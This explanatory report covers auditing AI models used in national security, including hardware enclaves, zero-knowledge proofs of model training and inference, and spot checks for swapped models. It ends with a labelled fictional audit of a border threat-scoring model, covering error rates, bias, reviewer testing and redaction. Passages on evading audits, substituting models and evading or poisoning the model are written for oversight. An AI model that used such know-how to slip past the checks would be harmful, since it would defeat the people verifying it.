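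Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclave hardware that let them extract data or interfere with the enclave, and manufacturers have issued fixes. An attestation includes the version of the chip's internal software, so an auditor can reject machines that lack the latest fixes, but this does not protect against unreported flaws. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware. This makes a false result less likely but increases the risk of a leak, because breaking one enclave is enough to expose the secrets.

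Despite these problems, the US standards agency NIST plans to use OpenMined's software to run AI evaluations that involve sensitive data. It expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

### Proofs that need no special hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The person checking the proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip manufacturer.

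The prover first writes the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. For example, a model often has to divide *a* by *c* and round the answer to the nearest whole number, *b*. The prover can express this as

2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, where *r* is at least 0 and less than 2*c*

Here *r* is a remainder, not the random value in a commitment. If *a* is 7 and *c* is 2, the left side is 16. The correct answer, 4, leaves a remainder of 0. A false answer of 3 leaves a remainder of 4, which is not less than 2*c*, so the check fails.

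Running a model takes millions or billions of such steps, and the verifier must not see the numbers in them. The prover therefore encodes all the steps as polynomials and commits to those. If every step is correct, a certain equation between the polynomials holds at every point. If one step is wrong, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, which can be equal at no more points than their degree. The verifier checks one random point. With polynomials of degree one million and 10^76 points to choose from, a false proof would have about a 1 in 10^70 chance of passing. The prover also adds random values to keep the check from revealing the secret numbers.

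*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, an early system that uses such proofs. The developer first commits to the training data and the finished model, and proves that training on the data produced the model. An auditor can then ask a question about either, and the developer returns the answer with a proof that it is correct.

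The researchers tried ZkAudit on small image classifiers, the largest with about 3.5 million parameters, and on a small film recommender. For the largest classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. The researchers estimated the cost of several audits from cloud prices:

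| Question | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Where does a film rank among the recommender's choices, to within 5 percentage points? | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do any of 1,020 training images closely resemble a copyright holder's work? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the developer had trained the recommender differently? | $8,456 |

The second audit cost 25 times as much as the first because it needed 25 times as many samples. The last audit was expensive because the developer had to train the model twice and prove both runs.

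ZkAudit reveals the model's architecture, though not its parameters. It also does not protect against tampering with the training data. If border officers had wrongly marked thousands of travellers as suspicious, the developer could still prove that it had trained the model correctly on those records.

Proving how a large language model was trained is much harder because training is long and complex. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids the problem by testing only the finished model. The developer commits to the model, the auditor chooses pieces of text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. Generating the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover only the operations the researchers measured, so a complete proof could take longer. Checking the proof took less than half a second.

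*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) judged zero-knowledge proofs too demanding for models with tens of billions of parameters. That may change because the field is moving quickly, but for now an enclave is more practical for an extensive test of a large model. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) similarly recommends zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which nobody wants to trust the hardware, and enclaves or sampled checks for large volumes of work.

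Some security models could already be small enough to check this way. Software that ranks travellers using a few dozen fields from a booking record, for example, can be far smaller than a language model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a decision tree (a model made of simple yes-or-no questions) was trained under a fairness constraint, without revealing the tree or its training data. An ethical auditor could use such a proof, but would still have to ask who chose the constraint and whether it was the right one.

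### A valid proof of a poor test

None of the three techniques checks whether the test itself is useful. An enclave would have correctly run the random-number generator behind one of New York's hiring audits and signed the result. It would also sign a low error rate for the translation model if the review body tested only news articles.

Secret tests make this harder to notice because outsiders cannot judge the questions. The auditor could publish a description of the test and have a second cleared expert examine the questions before the audit. If the messages are later declassified, the auditor can release them with the random value, and anyone can check that they match the original commitment.

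The signed result also covers only what went into the enclave. An attestation for the AI model used at Minab would not have covered the wrong database entry or the dismissed warnings. An auditor still needs contextual access to examine those.

### Checking the model in use

An agency could pass an audit with one model and then use another, perhaps because a technician installed the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol checks for this. The live system also runs in an enclave, which retrieves the signed audit result before the vendor loads the model. The enclave then hashes the model and shuts down if the result does not match the audited model's hash. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the question and the audit result.

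If someone complained about a wrongful arrest two years later, an auditor could use the statement to find out which model had translated the suspect's messages. The check would also have to cover settings stored outside the model, such as its instructions or the score that triggers an alert, because changing these can affect the results without changing the model's hash.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a way to check a model without revealing it or relying on an enclave. In FlashProve, a system Anthropic developed with outside cryptographers, the provider commits to a model and then uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that each response came from it. *NanoZK* (2026) takes a similar approach but proves each layer of the model separately. NanoZK's proofs take minutes, so it is better suited to important decisions and spot checks than to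 checking every answer.

Spot checks may be enough to deter an agency from deliberately substituting a different model. If it sent 1% of its requests to another model, checking 300 random answers would have about a 95% chance of catching it. The agency would have to commit to all its answers before the auditor chose which to check. Otherwise, it could prepare honest proofs for those answers and cheat on the rest.

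Updates pose a practical difficulty because retraining a model changes its hash, so a strict check would block the new version until someone audited it. An agency could reasonably object to losing its translations during a hostage rescue. It could keep the last audited version as a fallback, and allow a named officer to override the check if the system records the override and alerts the auditor.

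### Why classified networks are harder

The OpenMined pilots ran in commercial clouds. In the 2024 test, Trask and colleagues had to change firewall rules so that the two organisations and the enclave could communicate, and they relied on Microsoft and Nvidia services to verify the attestation. A classified network is usually not connected to the internet, so an enclave there could not contact such services or fetch an audit result from a public log.

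The agency could run a verification service inside the network instead. Staff would have to bring in the manufacturers' certificates and lists of withdrawn chips on approved media and keep them up to date. If the lists were three months old, the service might accept a chip that its manufacturer had since declared unsafe. The review body would also need to control or inspect the service, because otherwise the agency would be verifying itself.

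Getting evidence out of the network is also difficult. A signed statement for every translation would contain no secrets if it held only hashes, but an adversary could infer from a sudden rise in the number of statements that an operation had begun. The review body could instead keep the full log inside the network and publish a single hash of it each month, regardless of activity. This would make changes to old entries detectable, but would not reveal whether the agency had failed to log something in the first place.

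A cleared inspector with direct access to the system may be able to use a simpler method: arrive unannounced, hash the model on the live server and compare the result with the commitment. To check earlier use, the inspector could run 100 logged messages through a sealed copy of the audited model and look for translations that differ in meaning. Small differences in wording would not prove that the model had been swapped, since language models can give slightly different answers to the same input. These checks need no special chip or new kind of proof, but they depend on the agency keeping the messages and on the inspector having the right to enter the building.

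## A worked audit of a fictional threat-scoring model

After confirming that the right model is running, an inspector still has to find out how well it works and how people use it. No security auditor appears to have published an AI model's error rate, so the system in this example is fictional, as are all the figures and findings about it.

An imaginary border agency uses Lantern, a model built by a private vendor, to score the 10 million people who fly into the country each year. Lantern bases each score, from 0 to 100, on booking details, past journeys and watch lists. If a score passes a secret threshold, a reviewer at the agency reads the traveller's file and decides whether officers should stop the traveller on arrival.

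Of the 10 million, 100 are real threats, meaning people travelling to commit terrorism or another serious crime. Nobody would know this number for a real system, but fixing it here shows how the other figures depend on it. The auditor is a review body with a legal right to examine records, staff and software at the agency and the vendor.

### The checklist

Several published frameworks offer questions for such an audit. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute, draws on 28 interviews and an industry workshop to design a "system card". The supplier and the security agency fill it in together, with evidence on the system's legal basis, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. GAO's framework for US agencies covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and includes procedures for auditors, according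 to FedScoop's *GAO issues AI accountability framework for agencies*. Horsley summarises a 2020 list of questions for US intelligence agencies, which covers when a human will be involved, who is accountable for the results and how often the agency will review the tool.

The closest thing to a set of legal criteria comes from *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), in which the EU's Court of Justice set limits on how EU countries screen airline booking data for terrorists and serious criminals. Lantern's imaginary country has adopted the court's standards. Before the audit began, its parliament also set the failure conditions below, so that neither the agency nor the auditor could adjust them to suit the results.

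| Stage | Question | Evidence | Access needed | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and purpose | Does the law allow this use, and do staff keep to it? | Statute, approvals, a random sample of searches | Contextual | Staff search for a purpose the law does not allow |
| Data origin and age | Where did the data come from, and is it still correct? | Source records, dates, training labels compared with case files | Contextual, at the agency and the vendor | Nobody can trace a source, or over 2% of sampled watch-list entries are out of date |
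| Model performance | How many threats does Lantern catch, and how many harmless people does it flag? | Tests on known cases, a year of alerts and their outcomes | Black-box, plus records of outcomes | The test cannot rule out a catch rate below 80%, or Lantern flags over 15,000 harmless people a year |
| Effects on groups | Do some groups suffer more false alarms? | False positive rates by group, repeat runs with data fields removed | Black-box and contextual, with white-box access to trace causes | One group's rate is over twice that of other travellers, and the agency cannot justify it |
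| Human review | Do reviewers notice Lantern's mistakes? | Planted test cases, review times, written reasons | Contextual, with permission to add cases to the live queue | Reviewers accept over 10% of known false alarms |
| Security | Can someone evade, corrupt or steal the model? | Simulated attacks, access logs, the vendor's security records | White-box | Testers can reliably evade Lantern using public information |
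| Changes after deployment | Did the agency test the version it is using? | Version history, hashes, test results for each update | Contextual, plus black-box access to old versions | An untested version goes live |
| Complaints and redress | Can someone get an error corrected? | Complaint files traced back to the original alerts | Contextual | A known error leads to another stop |

A completed system card would save the auditor weeks of work, but most of it is the agency's and the vendor's own account. A government official told Powell and Oswald that people could "just write down an opinion" on the model cards already in use. Powell and Oswald therefore want evidence for each claim, and want one group to fill in the card and another to assess it. Both groups could still work for the agency, so an independent auditor should repeat the most important tests.

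### Purpose and data

The European court allowed countries to screen air travellers for terrorism and serious crime with at least an indirect link to air travel, but not for ordinary crime. Lantern scores every traveller automatically and also lets staff look up a traveller by name. To check whether staff respect the court's limit, the auditor draws 300 of these name searches at random from the logs and compares each with its case file. Twelve were for people with unpaid fines. Lantern fails this stage however well the model works, because the law does not allow that use.

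The auditor next checks Lantern's training data. The vendor trained the model to recognise threats using records of 5,000 past travellers whom officers had marked as suspicious. The auditor compares 200 of these labels with the case files and finds that 70 were based on an officer's hunch that nobody ever confirmed. The model has therefore partly learned whom officers distrust, and more computing power or a better algorithm would not fix this.

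Better labels are hard to get because real cases are rare. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that data mining was less helpful against terrorism than against consumer fraud, because so little was known about which patterns indicate terrorist activity. Methods have improved greatly since 2008, but a border agency still has few confirmed terrorists to learn from, while a bank has thousands of confirmed frauds.

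Old data can be as harmful here as it was in the targeting database at Minab. The auditor checks 300 watch-list entries with the police forces that supplied them and finds that nine (3%) concern people whom the police cleared over a year ago. This exceeds the limit. The agency receives new names every night but has no process for removing old ones when the police clear someone.

### How often the model is wrong

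Lantern catches 90 of the 100 threats and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Both figures sound good. But almost all of the 10 million travellers are harmless, and 0.1% of them is about 10,000 people. *Precision*, the share of flagged people who really are threats, is therefore very low:

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) = 0.9%

Only about one in 112 flagged travellers is a threat. Someone who hears that Lantern catches 90% of threats might assume that a flagged traveller is 90% likely to be one. This mistake, which ignores how rare threats are, is called the *base rate fallacy*.

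The vendor could truthfully advertise Lantern as 99.9% accurate, since it classifies that share of travellers correctly, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.999% accurate.

Improving Lantern's catch rate would barely help, since precision would rise only to 1% even if it caught all 100 threats. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could flag no more than 90 harmless people a year, or nine in every million. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR* describes a similar system that searches a million people for 100 terrorists with a 1% error rate. It finds 99 of them and flags 9,999 innocent people. Lantern's false positive rate is ten times lower, but threats are also ten times rarer among its travellers, so its precision is about the same.

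Real systems have this problem too. The CJEU cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, when human review found that at least five in six people flagged by automated screening had been flagged wrongly. That is much better than Lantern's 111 in 112, but the European figure includes matches with lists of wanted people, which should be easier to get right than predictions about strangers.

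Lantern can still be useful despite its low precision. A flagged traveller is about 900 times as likely to be a threat as a random traveller, whose chance of being one is 1 in 100,000. A flag is therefore a good reason to read someone's file, but not to detain them.

The agency can also change the threshold. In their card, Powell and Oswald ask for precision and *recall*, the share of real cases caught, at different thresholds, because a single pair of figures hides the agency's choice of threshold.

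| Threshold | Threats caught, out of 100 | Harmless people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 60 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Current | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Lower | 97 | 60,000 | 0.2% |

### What a small test can show

A real auditor would have to estimate the catch rate. To do so, the auditor collects the records of 40 past travellers whom courts later convicted, disguises the records and runs them through Lantern, which flags 36, or 90%. With so few cases, however, chance can greatly affect the result. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty in a percentage, gives a 95% interval of 77% to 96%, so Lantern could be missing between 4 and 23 of the 100 threats each year.

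Lantern fails this test because the parliament required evidence that the catch rate was at least 80%. The agency objects that the measured rate was 90%, and it may well be right that the model is good enough. If Lantern had caught 144 of 160 cases, also 90%, the interval would be 84% to 94% and Lantern would pass. But a country with 100 threats a year may not have 160 convicted travellers to test the model on. The auditor should report that there are too few cases to show that Lantern meets the standard, not that Lantern is bad.

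The 40 cases may also be unusually easy, since they are all people the authorities caught. The model's data on someone who has never attracted attention may look quite different. The auditor must also make sure none of the cases were in the training data. If ten were, and Lantern flagged all ten, the fair result would be 26 out of 30, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

The vendor presents a test of its own, in which Lantern scored 3,000 harmless travellers and flagged none of them. That does not establish a false positive rate of zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 3,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. To find the highest rate that would still produce such a result 5% of the time, the auditor solves

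(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.1%

A shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials. The vendor's perfect score is therefore just about compatible with Lantern's 10,000 false alarms a year.

False alarms are much easier to count than missed threats, because the agency records every alert but there is no list of the threats Lantern missed. The auditor can follow up a year's worth of alerts and see how many of the people flagged turned out to be harmless.

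### Effects on groups

One million of the travellers, a tenth of the total, belong to an ethnic minority, but they receive 3,000 of the 10,000 false alarms. Their false positive rate is 0.30%, compared with 0.078% for everyone else (7,000 out of 9 million). Harmless members of the minority are almost four times as likely to be flagged as other harmless travellers. The auditor compares false alarms because New York's impact ratio would not show how many of the flagged people were harmless.

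The agency might argue that the minority includes more threats, but even a doubled risk would not explain a fourfold rate of false alarms. Suppose the minority includes 20 of the 100 threats, twice its share of travellers, and Lantern catches 18 of them. Precision is then 0.6% for the minority and 1.0% for everyone else, so an alert about a member of the minority is still less likely to be right.

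The auditor cannot check whether Lantern catches threats equally well in both groups. If eight of the 40 known cases belong to the minority and Lantern flags seven, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate in that group runs from 53% to 98%, which is too wide to be of much use.

To find the cause, the auditor removes one data field at a time and runs the year's bookings again. Without the field that records whether someone else paid for the ticket, false alarms for the minority fall from 3,000 to 1,400, and Lantern still catches 35 of the 40 known cases. Relatives in this community often pay for each other's flights. The agency never gave Lantern data on ethnicity, but the CJEU's ban on discrimination also covers neutral criteria that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The agency would struggle to justify keeping this field when removing it has so little effect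 on detection.

This test requires knowing which travellers belong to the minority, but the agency has no such list because the European rules forbid processing booking data that reveals race or religion. A national statistics office could match a sample of travellers to census records, perhaps inside an enclave, and give the auditor only the totals for each group.

### Testing the reviewers

The European court accepted a high number of false positives largely because people check each match. It said the suitability of the whole system "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of that check. A small team could carefully examine the 28 or so alerts Lantern produces each day, but the auditor still has to find out whether the team actually does this.

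A common worry is *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that it can lead even knowledgeable people into obvious errors. Recent experiments with military participants suggest it is not inevitable. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI was wrong and participants had enough information to notice, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjustment for differences such as knowledge of AI.

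Both groups rejected correct advice from the AI much more often than they accepted wrong advice, though some participants may have rejected it because they were confident in their first answer. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

A study in Israel also found reluctance to trust AI. The researchers tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026), by one of the researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that giving them more detail removed the difference. The study found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky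 warns against relying too heavily on a single experiment.

Lantern's reviewers may not behave like either group. They work through alerts every day, and nearly all are false, so they may start dismissing them without much thought. They may also accept too many, because a reviewer who lets a terrorist through could lose their job, while one who stops a harmless traveller will probably never hear about it. The auditor has to measure both kinds of mistake.

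For 80 days, the auditor adds three planted cases a day to the queue. Of these, 200 are known false alarms, based on past travellers whom investigators cleared, and 40 are real threats from old cases. All have new names and invented bookings. The reviewers know that such tests happen but not when, because people tend to take more care when they know they are being tested. If a reviewer accepts a planted case, the auditor's software intercepts the order before officers act on it.

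Half of the planted false alarms resemble travellers from the minority, because reviewers may be more willing to accept a machine's advice when it fits their prejudices. Christian Thönnes and Niovi Vavoula raise this problem in *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) and point out that it may be harder to detect than ordinary automation bias.

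| Planted cases | Number | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, minority travellers | 100 | 40 |
| False alarms, other travellers | 100 | 20 |
| Real threats | 40 | 36 |

Reviewers fail by a wide margin, since the limit was 10%. If they treat real alerts the same way, officers stop about 1,200 harmless people from the minority each year and 1,400 from the rest of the population. Harmless minority travellers are then almost eight times as likely to be stopped as other harmless travellers, so human review has doubled the bias in Lantern that it was supposed to correct.

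Reviewers remove about 7,400 of the 10,000 false alarms, which raises precision from 0.9% to 3%. But they dismiss a tenth of the real threats Lantern flags, so Lantern and its reviewers together stop 81 of the 100 real threats.

The results do not show whether the AI caused the reviewers' mistakes. To find out, the auditor could plant a second set of cases and label them as referrals from a human officer, much as the West Point researchers did with their analyst. If reviewers accept just as many of those, they would need more time, better information or clearer rules about what justifies a stop, rather than training to be sceptical of AI. The CJEU requires objective criteria for these reviews, and the auditor could start by asking each reviewer which criteria they use.

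### Security, updates and complaints

The auditor's security team first tries to get past Lantern using only public information, and fails. With white-box access, the team evades detection in 18 of 20 attempts by making small changes to bookings. Lantern still passes, because the criterion covers only attacks that use public information. But the result shows how much damage an insider could do, and why the agency has good reason to hide the threshold and the field weights.

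The team also checks whether someone could corrupt the training data, for instance by marking an accomplice's past journeys as harmless. It asks who else buys the vendor's software, as Powell and Oswald recommend. If a foreign airline used the same model, someone there could practise evading it without approaching the border.

The auditor also checks for changes to the model itself. The CJEU ruled out systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight they give them, without human intervention or review. Lantern does not do this, but the vendor sends updates. The version history shows that the agency installed one in May and used it for 11 weeks before testing it. The auditor runs the 40 known cases through a saved copy of that update. It flags only 29, and the seven missed cases that the previous version caught all share one booking pattern. The agency had already returned to the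 previous version because the update was slow, without realising that the update also missed more threats.

A model can also get worse without any update. If a budget airline opens a new route, thousands of holidaymakers may start booking in a way that used to be rare and suspicious. The European court requires authorities to review their criteria regularly and use what they learn to reduce false positives. The auditor would compare monthly false positive rates and ask what staff did when the rate rose.

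The auditors examine complaints last. Officers stop about 2,600 harmless people a year, but only 45 complained. The complaints office cannot see Lantern's scores, so it sent every complainant the same letter. One man who shares a name with a suspect complained after his second stop. Officers confirmed the mistake but stopped him four more times.

Under the CJEU's judgment, a traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves at that stage. If the case reaches a court, the judges and, unless state security is at risk, the traveller must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. Thönnes and Vavoula think this seems to imply that the authorities must notify people whose matches a reviewer has confirmed. Lantern's agency notifies nobody,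 so most of the people it stops do not know there is anything to challenge.

### Whether the false alarms are worth it

Even if the agency corrected all these failings, Lantern might still be *disproportionate*, meaning that its harm to people's rights outweighs its benefit to security. The CJEU described this kind of screening as a serious interference with privacy because it is continuous, untargeted and systematic. Error rates don't measure this interference, which affects all 10 million travellers, including the great majority whom Lantern never flags.

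The court accepted that screening could be appropriate despite its many false positives, noting that it had already helped identify dangerous passengers. Thönnes and Vavoula object that the judges never said how many false positives would be too many and did not address the base rate problem, although it came up at the hearing.

The judges may have avoided giving a number because the same number can be reasonable in one system and unacceptable in another. If a stop means five minutes of questions, the 2,600 harmless people lose about 217 hours a year in total. If it means a missed connection and a night in a cell, some will lose jobs or miss funerals. The benefit also varies, since the other 81 people stopped might be planning bombings or smuggling drugs.

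Lantern's value also depends on what would have happened without it. Powell and Oswald's card requires the agency to compare the AI with options that use no algorithm. If ordinary watch lists would have caught 60 of the 81 threats, Lantern's contribution is the other 21, with roughly 124 wrongful stops for each. The agency may think those stops well justified if even one of the 21 had a bomb. A member of the minority whom officers have stopped three times may reasonably disagree while accepting the same figures.

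The same disagreement arises over the threshold. Lowering it would catch seven more threats and flag 50,000 more harmless people. An auditor can calculate those figures but has no special authority to decide whether the change is right.

The agency should not decide alone either. It would take the blame for a missed attack, while false alarms mostly harm other people, so it will tend to set the threshold too low. Parliament should instead define the permitted purposes and limit the number of wrongful stops, after hearing from the communities most affected. A judge or an independent commission could then decide whether this system is proportionate, and review that decision if an audit shows that the facts have changed. Judges may defer too readily to an agency's account of the threat, and so may politicians after an attack. But both can at least give public reasons for their decisions, and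 voters can remove the politicians.

### Who should read each finding

The auditor has found many failings, some of which would be useful to a terrorist. The auditor can publish much more by deciding who may see each failing than by making a single decision to classify or release the whole report. In the table below, the cleared auditor is a second expert who checks the first auditor's work, and the operator is the agency team that runs Lantern.

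| Finding | Public | Parliamentary committee | Cleared auditor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful searches | How common they were, the rule broken and the remedy | Also which units were responsible and who knew | The logs and case files | The searches to delete |
| Out-of-date and unconfirmed data | The share of each in the samples | Also which suppliers were at fault | The sampled records | The entries to correct |
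| Error rates | A rounded range and the number of false alarms | Exact rates at each threshold | The test cases and calculations | The types of case Lantern misses |
| Effects on the minority | The false alarm and wrongful stop rates for both groups | Also the field responsible and the effect of removing it | All the repeat runs | The field to remove |
| Human review | The share of planted false alarms accepted | Also results by team and staffing levels | The planted cases and the test schedule | Results and training needs, but not the cases or the next test date |
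| Untested update | The breach, its dates and the remedy | Also how many known cases the update missed | The booking pattern and test records | The booking pattern |
| Complaints | How many there were and how they ended | Anonymised examples | The full files | The errors to correct |

The operator does not receive details that would identify the planted cases, because reviewers who recognised them would pass the next test without doing their jobs any better. The committee can ask why an untested version went live without knowing the booking pattern.

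The public report could describe Lantern's error rates like this:

In a test on past cases, Lantern flagged between roughly 75% and 95% of known threats. The range is wide because few cases were available, so the test does not show that Lantern meets the legal standard of 80%. Last year Lantern flagged about 10,000 harmless travellers. Fewer than one flagged traveller in 100 was a real threat.

A newspaper or a member of parliament could use this to challenge a minister who called the system 99.9% accurate. A terrorist would learn that Lantern sometimes fails, but not the threshold or what kind of booking gets through. The rounding also matters because a statistician could work out from the exact interval of 77% to 96% that the auditor had about 40 cases, which might reveal how many plots the authorities had uncovered.

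The second example concerns the untested update:

From 12 May to 28 July, the agency broke the Border Screening Act by using a version of Lantern it had not tested. This version was less likely to flag some threats. The agency has withdrawn it and now blocks any update that has not passed a test. The auditor confirmed both changes on 4 September.

Readers learn which law the agency broke, how long the violation lasted, and whether anyone checked the repair. The booking pattern stays in the classified annex. The auditor waits until the agency has fixed the problem before publishing, since even a vague warning could encourage someone to try to exploit the weakness while it still exists.

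Because of this secrecy, outside readers cannot check whether the 40 cases were typical, repeat the calculation or look for a weakness the auditor missed. They cannot judge whether a different threshold would be fairer, because only the committee sees the alternatives. They also cannot tell whether "less likely to flag some threats" means a small drop in detection or a disastrous one. Members of the minority learn that officers wrongly stop them almost eight times as often as other people, but they do not learn that paying for a cousin's ticket may be part of the reason.
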